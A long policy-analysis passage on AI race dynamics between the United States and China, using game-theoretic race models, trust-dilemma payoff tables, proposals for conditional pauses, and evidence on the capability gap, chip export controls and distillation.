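The result is different in the first-finisher model, where the chance of winning cancels out and racing is worthwhile if d is greater than (p − q)/(1 − q). A state at least as careful as its rival should race if it minds losing at all. A state with p = 20%, facing a rival with q = 10%, should race only if d is above 0.11. The rival's recklessness does matter in this model, which is why so much depends on whether the second program can really do no harm. Race pressure raises the threshold for d in both models.

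### Models in which the players choose the risk

The earlier calculations took p and q as given and added race pressure by hand. In formal race models, the competitors choose how much safety to give up. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each draws a capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The losers can't cause one, so this is a first-finisher model.

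Each team also has a level of "enmity" towards the others, which is the same thing as d: the cost of a rival's success on a scale where disaster costs 1. The authors solve for the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone. For two teams and µ = 1, which makes the most that skill can contribute equal to the most a team can gain by abandoning safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

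| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row and eliminates it in the first. This complicates the argument of the last few paragraphs, because a large d is both a reason to race and a cause of the danger. If a state and its rival both hate losing, the state can't use its fear to justify racing and then calculate the risk using the low values of p and q that would hold if neither side were afraid.

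Disaster is more likely when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know neither, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster too. With no information and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the size of the advantage depends on how decisive the race is. Decisive races, where a small edge nearly guarantees the win, are usually more dangerous because cutting a corner raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the finding about information. Letting each side see the other's capability reduces the risk compared with letting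 each see only its own, except when the race is highly decisive.

One of their historical cases illustrates the mathematics. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. This apparent lead created race pressure, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

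The same paper then drops the assumption that only the winner's safety effort matters. It treats overall safety as a weighted average of both states' efforts, with the loser's weight anywhere from zero to a half. The larger the loser's weight, the more dangerous the race. The increase comes from the states' behavior, because an average doesn't add the two risks together as the independent-programs model does. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, going from a winner-only race to an equal split cuts each side's safety level by 45%, unless there was safety to spare at the start. Moving away from the first-finisher model thus weakens the case for discounting in two ways, since the second program adds its own danger and both sides become less careful.

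Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when two rival states deploy a technology they are still learning about. At each stage, a state can deploy it or wait until it understands it better. A state that is behind usually waits until it catches up, but if enmity is high and it is close enough to have a real chance, it gambles by deploying early. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This gives some support to racing to forestall a reckless rival, but the leader takes a bigger risk of its own by doing so.

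They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because a state may then use the most powerful version, which it would otherwise have left alone. A government that cites its improving safety research as a reason to worry less about p should check what it will be tempted to build as a result.

The model by Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, can be put on the same scale. They assume that a racing program carries a 15% risk and a pausing one carries none. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the paper plots. The formulas then imply that each state races whatever the other does if d is above about 0.39, and pauses whatever the other does if d is below about 0.10. Between those values, the two states are in a trust dilemma. A state gives up less by pausing here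 than in the calculations above, because it still has an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races.

None of these models estimates the real danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same rate and can't change that rate by spending more on research. This is a reasonable simplification, but it rules out a state that would build more safely than its rivals, and the best case for racing depends on such a state. The models are more useful for showing how competition affects risk. When the players choose their own level of safety, competition tends to raise the risk, and simple calculations that leave this out make racing look better than it is.

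### When the discount is correct

A state's own program adds little risk if the flaws that would lead it to disaster would do the same to the rival's, or if only the first system can do harm and the state is at least as careful as the rival. Both cases also require that the state's entry not make the rival much more careless, and that the time it could gain by holding back be of little use to anyone. Even if these conditions don't hold, its program adds little risk when the others are so dangerous that disaster is nearly certain anyway.

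For the United States, shared failure is the most promising of these, because American and Chinese laboratories use similar methods, and Chinese models trained on the answers of American ones might inherit some of their faults. But the two countries' systems probably don't share every serious fault, since laboratories differ in how they test, monitor and restrain them. A leader who thinks American laboratories are much more careful than Chinese ones can't consistently claim that the danger is the same whoever builds the technology.

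The time condition is harder for the leading country to meet. If both programs are heading toward the same disaster, the leader determines how soon it happens, while the follower adds no risk until it overtakes. China could therefore make this excuse more credibly than the United States can.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that a country's own pacing rules can raise global risk if they slow development late, when systems are already very capable and the follower can catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids some of this added risk. The leading country could fairly reject a badly timed slowdown on these grounds, but they would not justify rejecting a well-timed one.

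A state that fails these conditions may still go ahead because it dreads losing, and if d is high enough, the calculation will favor doing so. But its own program then carries nearly its full risk.

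## The reply that the argument causes the race it assumes

The calculations above assume that the rival will keep building whatever this state does. That assumption is the second step of the inevitability argument, and many opponents of the race dispute it. A rival may be racing partly because it expects this state to race, in which case a government that acts on the argument helps to make the assumption true.

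A leader in that position could predict a race correctly and still be partly responsible for it. A rival that is racing today may be reacting to what this state did last year, so its racing doesn't show that the race was inevitable. The inevitability argument depends on what the rival would have done if this state had held back, which is harder to observe.

### Two games with the same four outcomes

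Suppose a state and its rival each choose between holding back and racing. The tables below show how each ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell lists the state's ranking first and its rival's second.

In a trust dilemma, both sides like mutual restraint best:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

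In a prisoner's dilemma, the top two outcomes change places, and each side would most like to race alone:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let s be the chance that the rival holds back, and treat the ranks as numerical values. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4s + (1 − s) on average, or 1 + 3s, while racing is worth 3s + 2(1 − s), or 2 + s. Holding back is better if s is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 1 + 2s and racing is worth 2 + 2s, so racing is better by one point whatever the value of s.

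A forecast can therefore bring about a race in the trust dilemma. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is only 40% likely to hold back. Racing then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and holding back 2.2, so the United States races. Beijing had put the chance of American restraint at 60%, which favored holding back by 2.8 to 2.6. After seeing the American build-up, it lowers its estimate to 30%, which favors racing by 2.3 to 1.9, so it races too. American analysts then report that China is racing, as they expected. Each government chose sensibly given its forecast, but each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

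### How much trust is enough

The 50% figure comes from spacing the ranks evenly, and real stakes are unlikely to be evenly spaced. In general, the trust a state needs depends on what it loses by holding back alone instead of joining the race, and on what it gains by joining in restraint instead of racing alone. It equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

Katzke and Futerman score a state's outcome at 10 if both it and its rival hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

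Their example of a United States on the verge of superintelligence leads to a very different conclusion. If the United States has a 10% chance of losing control, and any Chinese system counts as the worst case, the American government should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too. The table and the example differ in how well a race can turn out for the winner. In the table, racing is nearly as bad as surrender, whereas in the example it succeeds nine times out of ten.

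Katzke and Futerman argue for the gloomier view. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage that even a nuclear arsenal could not offset. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centers while it still could. Such an advantage would also require AI capabilities to rise too quickly for anyone to catch up, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

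Keeping the program secret doesn't solve this problem. If foreign spies can steal the research, the rival keeps pace, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

This reasoning applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. A smaller advantage would also make defeat less frightening, since, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the losers might catch up in time. The danger of winning and the fear of losing thus tend to rise and fall together, though they needn't match exactly. A lead might be too small to provoke a nuclear power into war and still be large enough for the leading state to bully its neighbors for decades.

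### What decides which game it is

The two tables differ only in whether winning alone is better than nobody building. A state that wins alone still runs the risk of its own program. With a 10% risk, winning alone is better only if a safe victory would improve on a world without the technology by more than a ninth as much as a catastrophe would worsen it. With a 30% risk, the improvement has to be more than two-fifths as large as the harm. A minister who puts the risk at one in a million will therefore see almost any race as a prisoner's dilemma.

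Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other in four tables. They begin with what they take to be the race's supporters' view, a prisoner's dilemma that gives racing alone 4 points, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the mutual race to 1, because hurrying adds to the danger and makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a dangerous fault does little good if the developer is under too much pressure to stop. Next they lower racing alone to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. Finally they raise mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation reduces the shared risks and perhaps the risk of war.

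Only the last change produces a trust dilemma. Just before it, racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still do better to race. The conclusion therefore depends on the extra two points, which come from joint work such as safety research and inspections. Two governments that held back separately and distrusted each other might not get those points. However, the tables leave out the possibility that extinction is far worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen the case against racing. The authors warn that only the order of their numbers means much. Taken at face value, the numbers in the final table favor restraint when the rival is more than one-third likely to reciprocate.

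In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that although many groups are building AI as fast as they can, it doesn't follow that going fast is in their interest. She compares them to champions playing furious chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares them to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether each holds treasure or enemy soldiers. What other cities are doing is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

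Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination. She is right that both justifications require racing to be each side's best move, but a rival who misreads its own interests can still build a dangerous system. A state that knows the incentives form a trust dilemma knows what it should want. To predict what its rival will do, it also has to know what the rival believes, and it may need to try to change those beliefs.

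### How suspicion becomes a race

A government that buys chips in case its rival races looks much like one that means to win. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, described the resulting loop, in which the United States and China could each cite the other's moves as a reason for their own. American companies told Washington that whoever led in AI would dominate everyone else, and Beijing could hear them too. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In May 2024, China also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry.

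The fund was China's third such round of state investment in a decade, so American restrictions can't be its only cause. It also paid for chips, which a country may want for many reasons besides superintelligence. The episode shows that the two governments react to each other over AI hardware, but it doesn't show that American restraint would have produced Chinese restraint.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives an example closer to the inevitability argument. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If Congress had followed the advice, Mateusz argues, it might well have started the race the commission thought it was responding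 to. He also points out that a plan that looks like a good bet when a country is considered alone can become a bad one once other countries respond.

Talk of a race also attracts money and people, and those people then have reasons to keep the talk going. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used China to argue for defense contracts and against regulation. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while executives of Palantir and Scale AI, two of its suppliers, warned of Chinese ambitions and their companies won large contracts. People from the same circles also moved into government, including Michael Kratsios, who went from Scale AI to a senior technology post under President Trump.

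The article's earliest and most telling case is from 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

The warnings could still be true. An executive can profit from a real threat, and some of these executives had held their views for years. But a government shouldn't get this forecast mainly from companies that benefit from it, because they have little reason to look for signs that China would hold back.

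Race talk can also weaken people in the rival country who want restraint. The American government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, while researchers and officials from many countries were at an AI conference in Shanghai. The government wrote in the plan's first line that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is only one person's account, but something similar happens in American politics, where anyone proposing a slowdown has to explain what to do about China.

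The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with the article's author on the study behind it, calls the idea of a race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer reports that he thinks the idea distorts what China is doing and could also be self-fulfilling. American rhetoric could push China into racing for superintelligence if it was not already doing so. Both objections are weaker if Chinese leaders had already decided to race, because the rhetoric would then be less false and could do less to cause a race.

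Two governments can even reason their way into a race without watching each other. Each considers the same technology, decides the other side can't be trusted and works through the same four steps. Vitalik finds in Alexander's plan the belief that the good guys should accelerate, and an official in Beijing could just as easily believe that of their own side.

If the argument for discounting the risk seems compelling in Washington, it probably seems compelling in Beijing, and if Americans can reject it, perhaps the Chinese can as well. But a change of mind in one government won't influence the other unless somebody there sees it. The two governments also differ in ways that could lead them to different answers, most obviously in that one is ahead. The similarity in their reasoning is therefore more useful for predicting what the rival will do than for influencing it.

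### The chance of stopping a rival

The first-finisher example from earlier gives a rough idea of how likely restraint must be to stop the rival before it is worth trying. The state's program carries a 10% risk, the rival's carries 20%, the state finishes first 70% of the time, and the total risk if both race is 13%. Let r be the chance that the rival goes ahead if the state holds back. The total risk under restraint is then 0.20r, which is less than 13% if r is below 65%. Restraint therefore needs more than a 35% chance of stopping the rival, a chance that the inevitability argument assumes is zero.

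A leader who also fears defeat needs better odds of stopping the rival to justify restraint. Suppose that losing safely is half as bad as a catastrophe, so d = 0.5. The expected harm from racing is then 0.13 plus half of the 24% chance of losing safely, or 0.25. If the state holds back and the rival goes ahead, the expected harm is 0.20 plus half of 0.80, or 0.60, so the expected harm from restraint is 0.60r. Restraint now needs about a 58% chance of stopping the rival to match racing.

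The table gives the break-even chance under other assumptions. The race-pressure column uses the earlier figures in which competition raises the two programs' risks to 16% and 30%. Zero means restraint is safer even if the rival is certain to go ahead.

| How bad a safe defeat is (d) | First-finisher model | First-finisher model with race pressure | Independent-programs model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
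| 0.5 | 58% | 49% | 35% |
| 1 | 63% | 59% | 50% |

In this example, even a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as the end of the world should hold back if restraint is at least 63% likely to work. That is a high threshold, and a skeptic about China could reasonably say that the real chance is far lower. But the skeptic then has to defend an estimate of what China would do, and can't do that just by pointing out that China is building AI now.

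Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, since restraint changes how the rival sees its own incentives, and a state that holds back can still offer an agreement or try deterrence. They discuss a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Such threats could lower r even without goodwill from the rival. They could also escalate into war, and they would work less well as better algorithms made huge data centers unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence is worth the danger.

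All these break-even figures rest on the generous assumption that a world in which nobody builds the technology is no worse than one in which the state builds it safely and wins. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy disagrees, arguing in the post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy also argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and be very hard to reverse. Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks there is little risk of a stop lasting extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

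The disagreement can change whether restraint beats racing. If a world without the technology is 5% as bad as a catastrophe, restraint in the first-finisher example (with d = 0) needs a 47% chance of stopping the rival to be the better choice, instead of 35%. If it is 13% as bad, restraint can't beat racing even if it is certain to stop the rival. A delay of a few years would presumably be far less bad than that, so someone who agrees with Grace can leave the earlier figures roughly as they are.

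### Stopping first and watching what happens

A state can practice conditional restraint, which means stopping first and saying it will resume if others don't follow. Geoffrey Irving proposed this for companies in November 2026, in reply to Scott Alexander. Irving is chief scientist at a new organization called Resolution. He used to work at several AI labs and at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of a debate that August.

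In Irving's plan, a leading company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. It defines the pause however suits its own teams, and works with other companies and countries to tighten the definition over time.

The AI Futures Project offers a version of this reply for states. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published on December 1, it recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without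 losing.

Restraint can be worthwhile at much lower odds of success if the state promises to resume when its rival doesn't stop. Suppose that a trial pause costs the United States some of its lead, so that its chance of finishing first drops from 70% to 60% if the race starts again. The total risk in a resumed race is then 14% instead of 13%. If the rival follows and stays stopped, the risk is zero. The trial therefore lowers the total risk if its chance of success is above about 7%, compared with 35% for irreversible restraint. With d = 0.5, the thresholds are 17% for the trial and 58% for irreversible restraint. A leader who thinks China probably wouldn't stop could still find the attempt worthwhile.

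A conditional offer can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival knows that its own racing will soon lead the state to resume racing, it can't expect to race alone for long. It has to choose between mutual restraint, worth 3, and a mutual race, worth 2. This works only if the state notices the rival's cheating quickly and can still catch up.

Critics first object that a pause uses up the lead. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). A country that uses up its lead early also won't have it later, when its models are more dangerous and a delay might do more good. Lifland accepts that the American lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary, which is why he believes the pause has to produce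 an agreement.

How much of a lead a pause gives up depends on which work stops. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the rest of the research continued. A pause with so little effect gives up hardly any lead, but for the same reason it would do little to convince a suspicious rival.

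An American pause may also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), less advanced research to steal. If so, each month of a pause would shorten the American lead by less than a month, though nobody knows how much less.

The next difficulty is deciding whether the pause has worked. A rival might slow down because it is short of chips, or announce a pause and keep working in secret, or ask for three more months of talks. Irving admits that a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about other people's strategies, which companies seldom do, so he doubts that a company would agree to a conditional pause any more readily than to an outright one. Governments have the same problem. It may never be clear that the Chinese leadership is determined to race "come what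 may", and American officials who disliked the pause could declare after a week that it had failed.

Suppose that in one case out of four, the United States mistakes a rival that is still building for one that has stopped, and stays paused while the rival finishes. The trial then needs a 16% chance of success instead of 7%, or 33% instead of 17% if d = 0.5. Both figures are still well below those for irrevocable restraint, but they show how much of the plan's advantage comes from being able to see what the other side is doing.

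Inspectors with enough access to confirm that a country isn't training a forbidden model may also learn about its military systems, and states have often preferred an arms race to that kind of exposure. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is easier to police than AI in general, because a project to build it would need enormous data centers and would be separate from the civilian economy. The claim about data centers still looks right, but the claim about separation was more plausible when they wrote in December 2024. By the autumn of 2026, commercial companies were using their own models to help build the next ones, so an inspector would have to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary business inside the same company.

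Lifland and colleagues suggest a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to run existing models, not to train new ones. This rule is much easier to check than a ban on capabilities research. Irving, by contrast, would let each company define its own pause. A company could then start right away, but its rivals would struggle to tell whether it had really stopped.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In October a working group led by the Berkeley professors William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, proposed one such tool. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) explains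 that factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Few companies can make advanced chips, and training a much better model would take a significant fraction of the world's computing power for months or years, so the group thinks such a pause could last at least a decade.

The group assumes that world leaders would prefer a pause if they could be confident of others' restraint or of catching cheats in time. It therefore takes the trust dilemma as given and asks whether states could solve it. Its plan also can't serve as one state's first step, because replacing the existing chips would take years and the plan would need the cooperation of the countries that make them. A government that paused first would have to rely on intelligence and whatever access its rival allowed. If the United States began with an eight-month lead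 and needed six months to be sure that China was still training at full speed, its lead would be two months when it resumed.

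## Whether rivals would go ahead if one state held back

That estimate assumed that the United States led by eight months and that China would keep training at full speed. There is a good deal of evidence about the size of the lead but much less about how China would behave if the United States paused.

People who say China would "go ahead anyway" could mean that it wouldn't stop, that it wouldn't even slow down, or that it would overtake the United States. One of these claims can be true while another is false, since China might refuse to stop and still take much longer to build a dangerous system.

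### How far behind China is

The gaps Epoch AI measured averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the very front between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States.

More recent figures are mostly lower. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AISI, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. On a broader index of abilities, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch's figure doesn't compare countries, but it is relevant to China because the strongest open-weight models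 are now Chinese.

Opinion was divided on how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, trailed the leading American models. Axios noted that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded to the release with a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked only the two newest American models above it. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and guessed six, partly because he thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

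The joint British and American cyber tests fit his view better than Fedasiuk's. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, which the best American models did about half the time. Kimi K3 may be closer to the best models in skills other than hacking.

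Chinese media tend to give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap of that size can still mean a lag of months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives scores on Epoch AI's index of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a difference of about 3%. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, an eight-point gap corresponded to a lag of four months, so a five-point gap would correspond to two or three months.

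A reasonable estimate of the American lead in released models is four to eight months, though it is shorter by a few measures. Companies in both countries may have better models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz says the lead is now fewer months than before "but the months are denser", since more happens in each. A four-month lead in 2026 may therefore be worth more than a seven-month lead was in 2024.

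### What Chinese developers get from American ones

Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so some have rented time on them in other countries. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules by acquiring servers with banned chips and using others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. In November Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting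 Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026).

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. Anyone who supplies American chips to a data center outside the United States needs a license if the center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That threshold is a small fraction of what a leading model needs. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia within days of the rule's announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

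Cornelißen calculates that Moonshot's next major model will arrive in mid-2027 if its releases slow to one a year. Z.AI had hoped to finish its own flagship by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to an unnamed person in a Reuters story carried by The Business Times. These forecasts rely on unnamed sources and concern a rule that is barely two weeks old, and companies may find ways around it. They may also learn to get better results from fewer resources. Z.AI has just released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size.

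Distillation gives Chinese developers a second kind of help. In disclosures from February and June 2026, totaled by SCSP, Anthropic attributed nearly 45 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic reported intercepting nearly 200 million more suspicious exchanges, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these firms and wants tighter rules against them. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) also describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

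Firms that copy frontier models switch quickly to the newest ones. MiniMax, a Chinese firm, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The copying is also hard for one company to prevent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot began using those companies' models when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

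The only estimate of how much distillation helps comes secondhand from inside DeepSeek. According to The News International, the company's researchers judged that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access. Distillation would therefore save them three to six months, a large part of the gap, but DeepSeek expects to stay within a year of the frontier without it. SCSP, which wants a crackdown, concedes that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own and that these can't be told apart from copied ones by test scores.

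Published research is harder to count as American help, because it now flows both ways. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. China now produces 41% of the top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. A follower can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable one, with a paper describing its method.

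### What would happen if the American frontier slowed

During an American pause, Chinese developers could keep distilling existing American models until there was nothing left to learn from them, so their dependence on distillation would do little to stop them from catching up. It would matter more after that, because to pull ahead they would have to make the next advances themselves, with fewer chips than the Americans had.

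How soon China caught up would depend on how much each side slowed. The table shows how many months it would take, assuming that both countries now progress at the same rate, as a steady gap roughly implies.

| | American lead of 4 months | American lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| US stops, China keeps its pace | 4 | 8 |
| US stops, China slows by a quarter | 5 | 11 |
| US halves its pace, China keeps its own | 8 | 16 |
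| US halves its pace, China slows by a quarter | 16 | 32 |

The fear that China would overtake the United States is well founded if the United States stops alone for a year. There is much less reason for it if the United States slows down for a few months, even if China never slows, and it hardly applies to ordinary regulation. If safety rules slowed American companies by 2%, the upper end of Scott Alexander's estimate, China would need more than 16 years to close a four-month gap.

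The last row of the table is the most interesting for the inevitability argument because it shows a delay without any agreement, even though China is still working as hard as it can. After 32 months, the American frontier has moved only as far as it would otherwise have moved in 16, and China has only just reached it, so safety researchers have gained 16 months. The quarter is a guess, but the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that an effect of this kind is real.

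The weakest assumption here is that rates stay constant. If AI systems increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems, a small lead could grow quickly, and a country that slowed at the wrong moment would lose more ground than these figures suggest. The same process would make each month of safety work before that moment more valuable.

The United States can improve its position by tightening controls on chips and distillation, and Amodei asked for that in the same September essay in which he called for a slowdown. The two proposals fit together well from an American point of view, but to Beijing they can look like a plan to hold China back while the United States slows down.

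### Whether China is in the same race

Some people who study China doubt that its government is trying to build superintelligence at all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Beijing cares more about using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 supports this view. Its main targets are for adoption, with use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably have let them keep buying it.

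There is also good evidence that China is trying to build the most advanced AI. Its national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of leading the world by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba has announced a path to superintelligence. Chinese companies are also building very large models, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted cheap tools for factories. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and Z.AI designed its delayed flagship with about 3 trillion.

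The two bodies of evidence may be compatible, because much of the first concerns the government and much of the second concerns companies. Chinese companies may be trying to reach the frontier while their government mostly wants other things from them. In that case the government's wishes matter more, because it can restrain the companies. In November 2020, for example, it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company, two days before trading was due to begin.

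If Chan is right, China is less likely to race ahead during an American pause, since a country that mainly wants useful products can let others pay for the most expensive research. But it might not stop either, if it sees no reason to restrict successful companies that it doesn't think are doing anything especially dangerous. China's leaders could also quickly abandon their policy of patient adoption if they came to believe that superintelligence was close and that their rival had paused just short of it.

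### How China answered the calls to slow down

Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American debate of September 2026. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites several experts who saw Amodei's proposal and Speaker Johnson's refusal as two ways of protecting the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them a decisive advantage.

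Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade ministry institute, was more constructive. He said Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others in the same position, and that the major economies needed to coordinate because none could handle AI alone. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also called for joint development of AI for good and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder global rules.

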